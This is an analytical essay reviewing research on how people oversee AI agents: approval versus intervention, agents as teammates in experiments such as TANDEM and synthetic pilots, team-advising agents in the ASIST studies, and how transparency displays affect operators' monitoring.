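Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action. Passi and Singh would accept that as a goal, but doubt that most users are in such a position. The disagreement is easier to assess if one splits the task of stopping an error in two:

chance of stopping an error = chance of noticing it × chance of acting in time

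An agent that asks for approval waits for the answer, so the operator always has time to act, but her attention can lapse. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* cites a 93% approval rate, which could mean people barely read the requests or most of the actions were fine. The programmer Simon Willison thinks asking people to click "OK" every few steps will clearly not make them behave safely. An operator who intervenes only when needed may notice more because she is interrupted less often, but the agent keeps working while she thinks.

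Suppose a user notices 30% of errors when she approves every action and 60% when she watches the work as a whole. If the agent drifts slowly in the wrong direction and she has a 90% chance of acting in time while watching, then watching stops 54% of such errors and approval stops 30%. If the agent runs a command that deletes files within seconds, her chance of acting in time might be 5%, so watching stops only 3% of such errors, while approval still stops 30%. These numbers are invented, but approval would stop more of the fast errors unless she paid almost no attention to the requests.

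People seem to intervene mainly to correct errors that develop slowly. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, 65% of developers said they had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 54% because its approach was wrong or overcomplicated. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Intervention can therefore work well for overseeing an agent's direction, provided that something else limits the damage from a single action. An operator could restrict what the agent can access, or require approval only for actions that are hard to undo.

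The survey suggests that people who grant agents more autonomy don't generally add safeguards. None of 110 comparisons showed a significant link between autonomy and the use of safeguards. In 48 of 77 comparisons between the autonomy developers gave an agent in some activity and how they approved some type of action, more autonomy was linked with more frequent approval without close review. Developers did not make up for this by carefully reviewing the finished code. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of it, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The developers reported their own habits, but they are unlikely to have exaggerated their carelessness.

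The operator also has to know the work well enough to recognise when to step in. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people lose this ability when a system rarely needs them. The cooperative route planner and the developers' joint planning both suggest that some involvement in the work may help people keep this ability. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites several studies in which agents that a person reviewed and steered outperformed fully autonomous ones.

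Intervening only when needed is therefore the better method for an operator who understands the task, helped plan it and has restricted the actions she couldn't reverse in time. Without those conditions, it just means less oversight, and the survey suggests that many people who adopt it haven't set those restrictions. Anthropic's figures don't show which case is more common, because they measure how often users stepped in, not how many errors they let through.

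## What must people monitor when the agent is a teammate?

When an agent is a teammate, other people act on its work, and most of them had no part in instructing it. Lewis and colleagues imagined "promoting" a scheduling agent. If that agent sets the wrong priorities, nobody corrects the mistake before the schedule reaches the team.

Suppose the agent schedules a laboratory's only microscope. Ana has promised a colleague some images by Wednesday evening, but she made the promise over lunch, so the agent has no record of it and books her for Thursday. The schedule has no clashes or gaps, and anyone who checked it against the booking requests would approve it. The error is in the agent's model of the team's goals, so someone has to check the deadlines and priorities the agent is using as well as the schedule it produces.

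The agent also makes commitments. If it gives Ben a Monday morning slot and later moves him to make room for a more urgent job, both schedules may be reasonable, but Ben has already prepared samples that won't keep. The harm depends largely on whether the agent tells him in time. An operator who looks only at the current schedule can't see that the agent has broken a commitment, or that Ben still expects to have the Monday slot.

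Delays can also grow as they pass from one person to the next. Ana's colleague needs Thursday to analyse her images, and the statistician who takes over from him works only on Fridays. If the images arrive a day late, the colleague finishes on Friday evening and the project loses a week waiting for the statistician's next working day. The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) calls for a process to map the dependencies an AI system creates, to show which later work would suffer if the system failed or got worse.

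### The radar task and the oracle

Lewis and colleagues tested an agent as a teammate in TANDEM, their target identification task, which imitates the mental demands of the command centre on an Aegis missile cruiser. An operator selects a target on a radar display and looks up readings about it in menus. She has to decide whether it is an aircraft, ship or submarine, whether it is civilian or military, and whether it is peaceful or hostile, and then shoot it or clear it. Each new reading replaces the previous one, so she may have to remember five values while working out what they mean. In the team version, three people make one decision each. Each can look up only three of the five readings they need and must get the rest from the others.

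In this experiment, one operator at a single station worked with an agent that helped her identify the type of target. The agent presented its information in one of three forms: a list of readings and their values, a table that sorted the values into categories, or an "oracle" that named the type of target and gave its certainty. The information sometimes contained errors. Lewis and colleagues counted the oracle as a teammate because it made the whole decision, whereas the list and the table only helped with part of it.

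Operators performed best with the oracle, although the list and table allowed more precise monitoring. They were also best with the oracle at telling civilian from military targets, a decision the agent didn't help with. This suggests that the oracle helped partly by freeing their time and memory for other work. Lewis and colleagues give no sample size or significance test for these results, so it's hard to know how reliable they are.

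A high score also doesn't show that the operator was monitoring the agent. Suppose the oracle is right about 90 targets out of 100. An operator who accepts every answer without checking gets 90 right. Another operator who does check corrects five of the oracle's ten errors but wrongly overrules five of its correct answers, so she also gets 90 right.

Lewis and colleagues plotted accuracy separately with and without errors in the data, but accuracy doesn't show whether operators noticed the errors. An oracle that weighs five readings may name the right target even if one reading is wrong, and an operator who copies its answer will then be right without having noticed the bad reading. *Calibrating trust to integrate intelligent agents into human teams* reports that in the initial TANDEM experiments, the most transparent presentation led to both the best performance and the greatest reliance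 on the agent. If an agent is usually right, relying on it raises the score whether or not anyone checks its answers. To measure monitoring, researchers would have to count how often operators rejected the agent's wrong answers and how often they rejected its right ones.

### Why autonomy can make a teammate opaque

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) studied how well people could follow a teammate as its autonomy increased. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology each played a computer game with a software agent. Each pair had to find coloured blocks in nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. The two players couldn't see each other, and each saw only the blocks in the room they were in. The agent made no mistakes and remembered everything it had seen, but it told its partner only when it had completed a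 task. Each student played with four versions of the agent.

| Version | What the person tells the agent to do | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each basic action, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Find or deliver a particular colour | Where to search |
| 4 | Achieve the goal | Everything, including which colour to look for |

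Participants found the more autonomous versions less demanding to work with and gave them fewer commands, but found it harder to tell what these versions were doing and what they would do next. Both trends were statistically significant. Version 4 also got in its partner's way. Both players carried blocks of the same colour at once almost only with this version, and it blocked the person from entering a room far more often than the others did.

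A likely reason is that giving commands keeps a person informed. Someone who has just told the agent to find a red block knows that it is looking for one. With version 4, the person gave only one command and the agent didn't report what it was doing, so she lost this information. Johnson and colleagues left out such reports on purpose, so the experiment shows the effect of autonomy without communication. If version 4 had announced each colour before looking for it, it would have been just as autonomous and probably much easier to follow.

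The effect on performance is less certain. Average completion times improved with autonomy up to a point and then got worse, but the differences were not significant. About 20 of the 24 participants were fastest with a version other than version 4, the most autonomous one. This is close to the 18 expected by chance, since there were three other versions. Players lost only ten blocks in the whole experiment, five of them with version 4, which is too few to conclude much.

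Participants still preferred version 3. Fifteen thought it made the best team, while four thought version 4 did. One reason they gave was that version 3 was "automatic, but still have control".

### What team members need from one another

Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, started from what people need when they work together. They listed four requirements:

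- The members agree, often without saying so, to work towards shared goals and prevent breakdowns in coordination. Klein and colleagues call this the Basic Compact.
- They can predict one another's actions well enough to plan their own.
- They can direct one another, changing what a colleague does as conditions and priorities change.
- They maintain common ground, meaning the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share.

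Under the Basic Compact, anyone who is about to drop out has to warn the others. A driver rushing someone to hospital turns on the hazard lights because other drivers can no longer count on her to drive normally. Likewise, an agent that can't finish its part of a job has to warn its teammates, which in the laboratory would mean Ben as well as the operator.

Common ground takes continual work. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a shared display. The brigade commander still telephoned one of his staff, because the display couldn't show him whether that person had noticed the event. People working with an agent have this problem too. The microscope agent can post a new schedule and get no sign that Ben has read it, and Ben may not know whether a message he sent has changed the agent's plans.

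Klein and colleagues point out that an agent that adapts more readily to the people around it may become less predictable to them, which may make them reluctant to adapt to it. People often work out what a colleague is thinking by imagining themselves in the colleague's place, but this is usually a poor way to predict a machine.

The agent should also signal that it is in trouble before it fails. For example, cockpit automation that compensates for ice on a wing without telling the crew can hide a growing fault in the way Bainbridge described. Designers usually add an alarm that goes off at a fixed threshold. Klein and colleagues say such alarms typically go off too early, so that the agent keeps interrupting, or too late to be useful. Signalling takes time and attention, so they also want team members to keep the effort of coordination down.

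Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, had named two properties that designers should build into agents from the beginning, observability and directability. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, added predictability and defined all three for people as well as machines:

- Observability means that a team member makes the relevant parts of its status visible to the others, along with what it knows about the team, the task and the surroundings. The others must also be able to interpret what they see.
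- Predictability means that its actions are regular enough for others to rely on when they plan their own.
- Directability means that others can influence what it does, through commands, advice or warnings, and that it can influence them.

Ben could use all three. He might see that the agent believes his samples will keep until Tuesday, count on it never to move a booking at less than a day's notice, and mark his Monday slot as fixed. If he could see the mistaken belief but not correct it, he would know his samples were going to spoil but couldn't prevent it. Johnson and colleagues warn against simply maximising these properties, because too much information can be as big a problem as too little. Designers need to provide enough of each to support the ways team members depend on one another.

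### One dependency, worked through

Coactive design is a method for finding those dependencies. Designers break a joint task into steps and list the knowledge, skills and other resources each step requires. They rate how well each member could do the step and how well the others could help. A dependency is "hard" if a member can't do the step without help, and "soft" if help would only make the work faster or more reliable. The designers then work out who has to observe, predict or direct what for each dependency they decide to support.

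Johnson and colleagues used the method in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In one task, a remote operator had to make a simulated humanoid robot pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn on a valve. She saw only what her interface showed her, and the connection had a delay of at least half a second.

Someone had to check that the robot had a proper grip on the hose before it lifted. The robot could not check this itself, but the operator could if she could see its hand. This was therefore a hard dependency, but the team's first design gave the operator no chance to check the grip. It played back a recording of a successful grasp and lift as one automatic sequence, which failed repeatedly.

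The next version played the sequence one step at a time and showed the operator each step before the robot carried it out. That made the robot's actions observable and predictable, but if its hand was in the wrong place, she could only abandon the sequence and record a new one. The final version also made the robot directable by letting her change, repeat or skip a step.

The operator also needed a better view, because the robot's hand hid the hose from its own camera. The developers built a 3D model of the scene that she could view from any angle, and she changed the angle an average of 34 times per run in the five hose runs. The team used 50 recorded sequences during those runs. Half needed no intervention, and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight failures.

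The team won the competition with 52 points, against 39 for the runner-up. That is weak evidence for its design method, because the team may have won because it had better engineers or a robot that walked more reliably. The history of the grasping sequence is better evidence, since the robot and the task stayed the same while the developers changed what the operator could see and do. It also shows that a person can concentrate on the steps that a teammate can't check for itself and that later work depends on, rather than watch everything it does.

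### Synthetic pilots in aircraft crews

Some of the longest-running research on machine teammates uses crews of three who fly a simulated unmanned aircraft and photograph targets. *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a program that takes the pilot's place and exchanges typed messages with a human navigator and photographer. For each target, the navigator tells the pilot about the next waypoint, the pilot and photographer agree on an altitude and speed, and the photographer reports whether the picture is good. If the pilot responds slowly, the photographer may miss the picture.

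The program had about 2,400 rules for behaviour and a vocabulary of 58,000 words. With simple software partners, it scored 889 points over 120 test runs, compared with an average of 767 for pilots in the later experiment with people. Cooke and colleagues still expected it to do better alone than as a team player. They predicted that it would give and request information at the wrong times, do little to back up its teammates, and fail to adapt to differences between them.

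The review *Human–Autonomy Teaming* reports that crews with a synthetic pilot performed as well as crews of human novices, but both did worse than crews that included an expert. Crews with a synthetic pilot also tended to volunteer less information, whereas people in effective crews volunteer more information than they request. In another study with the same simulation, crews with a synthetic teammate responded more slowly to changes and took longer over each target than all-human crews. Another review, *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, found that such crews scored significantly lower on coordinating their awareness of a situation. It attributes this to the agents' failure to anticipate and coordinate, especially when something unexpected happens.

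An agent can also change how its human colleagues communicate. *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations* (2019) summarises three experiments that measured how repetitive each crew's pattern of messages was. The researchers recorded when each member sent a message, marked the moments when an earlier pattern recurred, and calculated "determinism":

determinism = recurrences that form part of a repeated sequence / all recurrences

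Crews' communication patterns were scored from 0%, where the pattern never repeats, to 100%, where it repeats perfectly. Crews with synthetic pilots coordinated in a very stable, rigid way, while crews of ordinary participants were less stable. Crews whose pilot was a trained experimenter fell in between and performed best. In a later experiment, the same moderate flexibility helped crews overcome automation failures, agent failures and cyberattacks. The paper concludes that a single member, human or machine, can change how the rest of the crew communicates over time. A supervisor who reads only the agent's messages could miss this change, because the first sign of trouble may be that the navigator has stopped volunteering information.

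People may also communicate differently simply because they believe a teammate is a machine. In one of the three experiments, all 20 crews had human pilots, but the researchers told the other members of ten crews that their pilot was synthetic. Cooke and Myers (2013), in *Issues Relevant for Synthetic Teammate*, reported preliminary observations from an experiment with the same deception: crews ignored the supposed agent and sent it terser messages than they sent to a pilot they believed was a remote human. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* describes a similar shift to brief, task-focused exchanges in human-AI teams, and warns clinicians that an AI may never share its information unless someone knows to ask for it.

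The synthetic pilot's limited language is now out of date, since agents built on language models converse fluently. But agents can still fail to volunteer the right information. Xu and colleagues found that coding agents' reports left out many facts that the agents could supply when asked.

### Is "teammate" the right model?

Klein and colleagues argue that people need to think of a machine as a participant in joint work, and reject the advice to build automation that people barely notice. The best reason to use the teammate model is that it makes designers ask who depends on the agent and what those people need to know. People depend on the agent whatever it is called, and Ben's samples spoil whether the laboratory calls its scheduler a colleague or software. The terse messages to the supposed synthetic pilot also suggest that people who see a partner as a mere machine may withhold information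 it needs.

The main objection is that the word "teammate" leads people to expect things an agent may not provide. Klein and colleagues shared some of this concern, writing in 2004 that no automation then available or expected soon could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They thought agents might eventually join teams the way a young child or a novice can, taking language literally and missing much of what was going on. Agents now have a better command of language than that, but their fluency may make the problem worse, because an agent that talks like an experienced colleague can lead people to assume it will also speak up when such a colleague would.

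This matters most when the agent reports nothing. Suppose one task in ten has a hidden problem, and neither a human colleague nor an agent ever raises a false alarm. If the colleague reports 90% of problems, her silence lowers the chance of a problem from 10% to about 1%:

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 0.011

If the agent reports only 20% of problems, its silence lowers the chance only to about 8%:

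(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 0.082

Someone who interprets the agent's silence as they would the colleague's will think the agent's work is about seven times safer than it is. Their trust is misplaced even if the agent never says anything false.

Existing experiments don't settle whether calling an agent a teammate causes this mistake. McNeese, Demir and colleagues found in *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming* that trust was related to performance in aircraft crews where a person played the autonomous agent. But crews may trust a pilot because it flies well, and a link with performance doesn't show whether they noticed its mistakes. The experiment in which crews believed their pilot was synthetic changed what they thought the pilot was, but not whether they regarded it as a colleague or a tool. A direct test would give similar teams the same agent, described to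 some as a teammate and to others as a tool, then compare how many of its errors they missed and how much information they withheld from it.

The teammate model therefore seems more useful to people who design an agent than to people who work with one. Designers can treat the model as a list of obligations, such as warning others before a commitment fails. The agent's colleagues need to know which of those obligations the agent meets. For instance, before the laboratory relies on its scheduler, Ben should know whether it will tell him when it moves his booking or whether he has to check for himself.

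## How can people judge an agent that supports the whole team?

An agent can also help a team without taking anyone's place. Ana and Ben's laboratory could leave the microscope schedule to a person and have an agent pass on messages, follow up on late requests and point out clashes. That agent would produce no schedule to inspect, so people would have to judge it by how much better everyone else worked.

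In *Towards a Model of Agent-Assisted Team Search*, Sukthankar, Sycara and colleagues studied where agents could help people search together, and described how civilian teams look for someone missing in the wilderness. Field teams report clues to an incident commander, who may receive more than she can absorb. Gaps can open in the search pattern, and false clues can distort her priorities. The table applies the main tasks of a team-support agent to such a search.

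| Task | What the agent does | An error that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Relaying information | Passes a report of a footprint to the commander | The report never reaches her |
| Reminding | Prompts field teams to update the shared map | The one team that forgot gets no prompt |
| Allocating work | Divides the ground among the field teams | A strip between two areas belongs to nobody |
| Directing attention | Puts the most important clues at the top of the commander's list | A false clue comes first |
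| Tracking progress | Marks the ground that teams have covered | The map shows a gully as searched when the team only walked past it |

### The TANDEM team experiment

Lewis and colleagues based their favourable view of this role on a second TANDEM experiment. Teams of three identified targets, and for about two-thirds of the targets they had to exchange readings. Each team worked in one of four conditions:

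- **No aid.** Team members looked up readings and passed them on by talking.
- **Individual clipboard.** An agent kept track of the readings each person had looked up, which helped with her own decision and kept the values handy for her teammates.
- **Team clipboard.** An agent collected readings from all three people and automatically passed each one to whoever needed it.
- **Team checklist.** An agent showed who could look up which reading.

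Teams with either team aid handled more targets per trial than teams with the individual clipboard. All four averages were between 2 and 5.5 targets, so one extra target would be a gain of at least a fifth. But Lewis and colleagues wrote only that the team aids "appeared" more effective, and didn't report the number of teams or a significance test. *Support of teamwork in human-agent teams* (Lenox, Lewis and colleagues, 1998) found that aided teams differed from unaided ones, and that practice and the difficulty of the targets also affected performance. That finding supports giving a team some kind of aid, but it doesn't establish that team aids work better than individual ones.

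The count of targets also does not show why the aids helped. The researchers expected the team clipboard to reduce talking and mistakes in passing on values, but a higher count could have other causes.

The checklist would be easier to oversee than the other team aid, the team clipboard. The task's design determined who could look up which reading, so a person could verify the list once, before work began. The clipboard passed on new values throughout the trial, so someone would have had to keep checking that they reached the right people. If the two aids help about equally, the checklist suits a team that can't spare anyone to monitor an agent.

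### Easier to build but harder to monitor

An agent needs less modelling to pass information to a teammate than to replace one. In TANDEM it needs almost none, because each decision always depends on the same five readings, and a short table could record who needs which. Lewis and colleagues also thought such agents would transfer easily from one kind of work to another, since their tasks depend little on the subject matter.

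These advantages shrink when relevance depends on the situation. A sweet wrapper beside a path is important if the missing child had sweets in her pocket, but an agent that doesn't know about the sweets may not forward the report. The difficulties Sukthankar and colleagues list for this role include recognising what teammates need before they ask, setting people's priorities and keeping shared information useful.

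TANDEM also made omissions easy to notice, because a person who needs five readings and has four knows that one is missing. But the incident commander doesn't know how many clues her field teams have found, so when no report arrives, she can't tell whether anyone found a clue.

### Who would notice the other 5%?

Suppose the field teams send in 200 reports during a search, and an agent gets 95% of them to the right person. Of the other ten, four go to the wrong person and six go to nobody.

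The searcher who sent a report doesn't know who received it. If the person who needed it never hears about it, she has no reason to notice that it's missing. Someone who receives a report meant for a colleague may realise that it's irrelevant to her, but she may also assume that the colleague has a copy.

Suppose two of the four wrong recipients tell the team, and someone waiting for one of the six lost reports notices that it is missing. Nobody has been careless, but the team learns of only three of the ten errors. The agent therefore appears to be 98.5% accurate (197 out of 200).

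The complaints are also misleading about what needs fixing. Two of the three concern unwanted messages, but lost reports outnumber misdirected ones by six to four. If the team sets the agent to send fewer messages in response, more reports will probably be lost.

To find the rest of the errors, someone has to compare what people sent with what others received. If she picked 40 of the 200 reports at random and traced each one, she would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. She would also need to know who should have received each report and have time to ask them.

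No one is responsible by default for judging an agent that supports the whole team, because no single person instructed it or owns what it produces. Prada, Homan and van Kleef (2024) warn in *Towards Sustainable Human-Agent Teams* that people who trust agents too much may stop taking responsibility themselves. For example, a searcher who used to radio the commander and wait for an answer may just file the report and move on. The team then loses the radio exchange, which had served as a check even though no one thought of it that way.

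### Advisers in simulated rescues

The simplest way for an agent to support a team is to relay information. DARPA's Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST) programme tested agents that watched people work and advised them on their teamwork. In its third study, teams of three searched a collapsed building in the computer game Minecraft. A medic diagnosed victims, an engineer dealt with rubble, and a transporter moved fastest and could detect victims in closed rooms. Each team completed two 17-minute missions, while an adviser sent text messages to one, two or all three members.

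The study also had comparison teams, which is unusual for research on this role. *TRIBE* (2026), which analyses what the players said to one another, lists eight groups: six with different AI advisers, one with a human adviser and one with no adviser.

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) built one of the six, which they describe in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*. Their agent received only measures of teamwork, such as whether players responded to one another's requests, and had no model of the building or the mission. It chose messages that it predicted would improve those measures. The researchers set up its model by hand and acknowledge that this involved a good deal of guesswork.

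The 13 teams that worked with this agent had the lowest mission scores in the study and were the worst at completing tasks they had started. They also had the highest scores for collective effort, above even the teams with the human adviser. A manager who looked at only one of these two scores would keep or remove the agent depending on which one they chose.

Neither result shows what the agent contributed. Its teams generally started with weaker gaming skills, and it sent fewer messages than any other adviser. Across the whole study, teams with a human adviser did not score significantly higher than teams with none. Either advice doesn't help much in this game, or the study was too small to detect the benefit.

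It is hard to include enough teams in this kind of research because each team provides only one result. Suppose an agent raises a team's score by half a standard deviation (a measure of how much scores vary between teams). To have an 80% chance of detecting that gain at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about 64 teams with the agent and 64 without, or 384 people in teams of three. With 13 teams of each kind, the gain would have to be more than twice as large for the same chance of detection. Few organisations have dozens of similar teams doing the same work, and even fewer would withhold an agent from half of them.

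Sukthankar and colleagues wrote that the few earlier experiments all found that teams with agents outperformed teams without them. The ASIST result breaks that pattern, but it concerns a harder kind of support. The earlier experiments included agents that found routes or passed on readings, while the ASIST agent commented on how people worked together.

### Judging one message at a time

Researchers can get more data from each mission by studying single messages. Pynadath and colleagues let their agent send each type of message only once per mission, then compared the players' behaviour before and after that message.

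One message reported that a player had not responded to a teammate's requests, and unanswered requests became less frequent afterwards in 12 of 18 missions. Another suggested helping a player who had at least five outstanding requests, and such backlogs became less frequent afterwards in only 2 of 20 missions.

The first result is weaker than it looks. If rises and falls were equally likely, 12 or more falls in 18 missions would happen about 12% of the time. The agent also tended to step in when things were going badly, and a bad spell often ends without help. The second result is too lopsided to be chance, but the message may not have caused it. Five unanswered requests take time to build up, so the problem might become more common later in a mission whatever the agent sends. Pynadath and colleagues suggest the message was irrelevant to the teams' goals, because this problem was almost unrelated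 to final scores.

Comparing teams that received a message with teams that didn't would be worse. Teams that received the report about unanswered requests averaged 46 unanswered requests per mission, while the others averaged 26. Someone who didn't know how the agent chose which teams to message might conclude that its messages made people ignore one another.

Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, may have made a similar mistake. They analysed 2,067 messages from the six AI advisers across 232 missions, about nine per mission. For one adviser, a larger share of messages about using map markers was associated with fewer markers placed (a correlation of −0.60). Bendell and colleagues write that the messages reduced marker use. But an adviser that notices a team neglecting its markers has a reason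 to mention them, which would produce the same correlation even if the messages helped.

In *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*, Williams, Bendell and colleagues (2023) examined all six advisers from the same study, comparing the share of each type of message with the team's score in its second mission.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with mission score |
|---|---|---|
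| Sharing information, such as where a victim was | 3.2% | +0.32 |
| Updates on the mission, such as the time left | 6.5% | +0.25 |
| Motivation, such as praise | 30.2% | −0.24 |

The advisers therefore most often sent the kind of message that seemed to help least. In one mission, players received the message "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes, which could be distracting. However, a correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in scores, and advisers may have sent more encouragement to teams that were already struggling.

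Another possibility is that advisers who sent a lot of encouragement were worse in other ways. Bendell and colleagues partly address this by reporting results for each adviser separately. Teams that received more motivational messages tended to score lower than others with the same adviser in one case, and to rescue fewer critically injured victims in another. But the researchers tested many such correlations without correcting for the number of tests, so some will be false alarms. The results for information and updates are a little more convincing because they fit the TANDEM experiment, where passing on facts also seemed to help.

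Developers could get better evidence by having an agent withhold a random half of the messages it would otherwise send. Because chance would decide which situations received a message, a difference in what happened next would reflect the message itself. The agent would also have to log each message it withheld, which would give the team a record of some of the times it stayed silent. A hospital or a real search team couldn't do this with urgent information, but it could with reminders and encouragement.

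### Can the team tell whether its adviser helped?

A simpler method would be to ask the people who worked with the agent. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) analysed 1,095 missions from a later ASIST study, in which 276 people in changing teams of three disposed of simulated bombs. They had one of two AI advisers, which commented on their teamwork but did not solve the task. According to Arizona State University's *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* (2024), the full set of 1,160 games is the largest public dataset on human-AI teams.

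After each mission, players rated their team and their adviser. Teams with higher scores rated their own planning and coordination higher. But the score had no significant effect on their ratings of the adviser, even when they were asked whether its recommendations had improved the score. Teams whose members had done well beforehand on measures of gaming or social skills did rate the adviser higher.

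The researchers suggest that players may have seen the adviser as separate from the team, or held it to different standards from their human teammates. Players may also have had no way to tell whether its advice helped. A strong team can succeed despite poor advice, so rating an adviser independently of the result isn't necessarily a mistake. Still, if the ratings depend on who gives them and not on how the mission went, they are poor evidence of what the adviser contributed.

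The players were mostly young men, with an average age of 20, and one took part in 131 missions. Professionals who had worked together for years might judge an adviser better, because they would know how their team performed without it.

People may also pay less attention to a team-support agent over time. The University of Southern California's Viterbi School of Engineering describes a study in which a virtual agent mediated conflicts in teams. Team members smiled, nodded and thanked the agent while they planned their mission, but engaged with it less as the exercise went on. When they failed, they did not entirely blame the agent. People who pay less attention to an agent are less able to judge its later advice.

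### When the agent assesses its assessors

Lewis and colleagues expected developers to add monitoring, correction and intervention to successful team agents last, though they thought people would come to accept these abilities. The ASIST advisers already did all three. One adviser sent a message saying that "Green", a player known by the colour of their outfit, had not removed any markers from the map, and suggesting that a teammate ask Green to do so. The advisers could also use results from tests that players had taken beforehand. Pynadath and colleagues' agent, for instance, received measures of players' anger and anxiety, and predicted that a team with an anxious member would cope less well with stress.

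This creates a conflict of interest, because the person the agent criticises often knows best whether the criticism is fair. A medic who ignores two requests because she is saving a critically injured victim has the same number of unanswered requests as one who misses two because she isn't paying attention, and an agent with no model of the mission can't tell them apart. The medic knows which description fits her, but she also has a reason to call the agent unreliable when it is right. Teammates it praises have a reason to call it reliable even when it is wrong.

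Removing such criticism would avoid the conflict, but might also remove some of the agent's most useful messages. Improvement followed the report that singled out an unresponsive player far more often than it followed the general suggestion that somebody should help. The agent sent the two messages in response to different problems, so their results aren't directly comparable. Pynadath and colleagues measured what players did afterwards, but not whether the person singled out thought the report was fair.

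Some of the resistance to these agents may come from a dislike of their role and have little to do with criticism. Larson (2021), in *Leading Teams in the Digital Age*, gave 63 teams a new AI member called Vero, which a hidden person controlled. Vero supported the team's cooperation, did part of the task, or did both. Teams liked it less when it only supported cooperation. Larson's results suggest that teams didn't mind the support but also wanted Vero to do some of the task. Prada and colleagues conclude from earlier research that people expect agents to be excellent at tasks, and neither expect nor appreciate their help with teamwork. A team-support agent may therefore get a low rating even when it performs well.

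People also need a way to contest an agent's assessment of them. In the bomb-disposal study, players could answer the adviser only by choosing from replies it had prepared, because the researchers wanted to be sure it could process them. A player who thought a criticism was unfair could explain why only if one of those replies fit. Agents built on language models can handle free text, so they don't need that restriction, but the player's explanation should also go to someone who can check it against what happened in the mission.

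## What should the operator be shown?

Whatever an agent's role, the person overseeing it usually depends on its trace, the record of its reasoning, actions and results. A complete trace is often too long to read. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 100 real programming sessions, which averaged about 54,000 tokens. Reading a record of average length would take nearly three hours at 5.3 tokens a second, the adult reading speed that Long and colleagues cite.

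A summary takes seconds to read but can leave out an error. Suppose a mother asks an agent whether annual passes to an aquarium would cost her family less than daily tickets. The agent can't find the price for a child, so it estimates one. If it reports only that it looked up the prices, multiplied them by four visits and compared the total with the cost of the passes, she would have no reason to suspect that one of the prices was a guess.

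Scali and Macredie (2019), in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency*, argue that this trade-off is unavoidable under time pressure. People can take in only so much in a given time, so an agent with more to communicate has to compress or omit some of it. In their example, an agent navigates for a human driver visiting a series of waypoints. The agent can give every waypoint's exact position and the planned order when there are few, but when there are many it might show only the exact position of the next one and where the waypoints are densest. They report no experiment, and accept that a more abstract account loses detail. A designer therefore has to work out which details an operator needs.

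### Plans, reasons and predictions

Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed an answer in 2014, the situation awareness-based agent transparency model. It adapts Endsley's three levels of situation awareness (perceiving, understanding and anticipating) to the question of what an agent should communicate. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, illustrate it with a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad:

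- **Level 1** is the agent's current state, goals and plan. The robot's display shows its location, its goal and its remaining resources.
- **Level 2** is its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. The display shows the main motive for the robot's current action, such as saving time.
- **Level 3** is what it expects to happen, how likely it is to succeed and how uncertain it is. The display shows when the robot expects to arrive and what resources it will use on the way.

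An operator who sees an agent's reasoning can correct the agent when it lacks information. Suppose a route planner avoids a bridge because its map marks the bridge as closed, but the operator has just heard that engineers reopened it. If the planner shows her this reason along with the route, she can tell it to ignore the closure. Otherwise, she may accept a long detour.

Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, tested the model with people planning missions for unmanned vehicles. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017) describe the design in *Humans and Autonomy*. In each of 24 scenarios, an agent offered two plans and recommended plan A. Participants also received alerts, which supported plan A in 63% of scenarios and plan B in the rest, so someone who accepted every recommendation would have been right 63% of the time.

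Each participant worked through eight scenarios with level 1 information, eight with levels 1 and 2, and eight with all three. Performance improved as the display included more levels. With either of the fuller displays, people accepted fewer bad recommendations and rejected fewer good ones. The extra information didn't increase their workload or slow their responses. Barnes and colleagues report the direction of these changes but not their size. Two of them also worked on the experiment and the model.

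A follow-up experiment tested information about uncertainty separately from the rest of level 3. Adding it to the display improved performance, most clearly by helping people reject the agent's plan when the alternative was better. People working with the squad robot understood it best and trusted it most when the display included its predictions, and adding information about uncertainty had no further benefit. The choice of display accounted for about 6% of the variation in their understanding of the robot's reasoning and about 10% of the variation in their trust. These results are weaker evidence about oversight than the planning experiment's, because more trust is an improvement only if the robot is trustworthy, and nobody had to catch the robot in a mistake.

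More information can also have drawbacks. In an experiment by Helldin and colleagues, details of sensor accuracy and uncertainty helped people classify targets correctly but slowed their decisions and increased their workload. In another experiment, participants guided a convoy with advice from an agent. Short explanations made them less likely to accept its bad advice, but unnecessary information hurt their performance.

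### Can a better display soften automation's failures?

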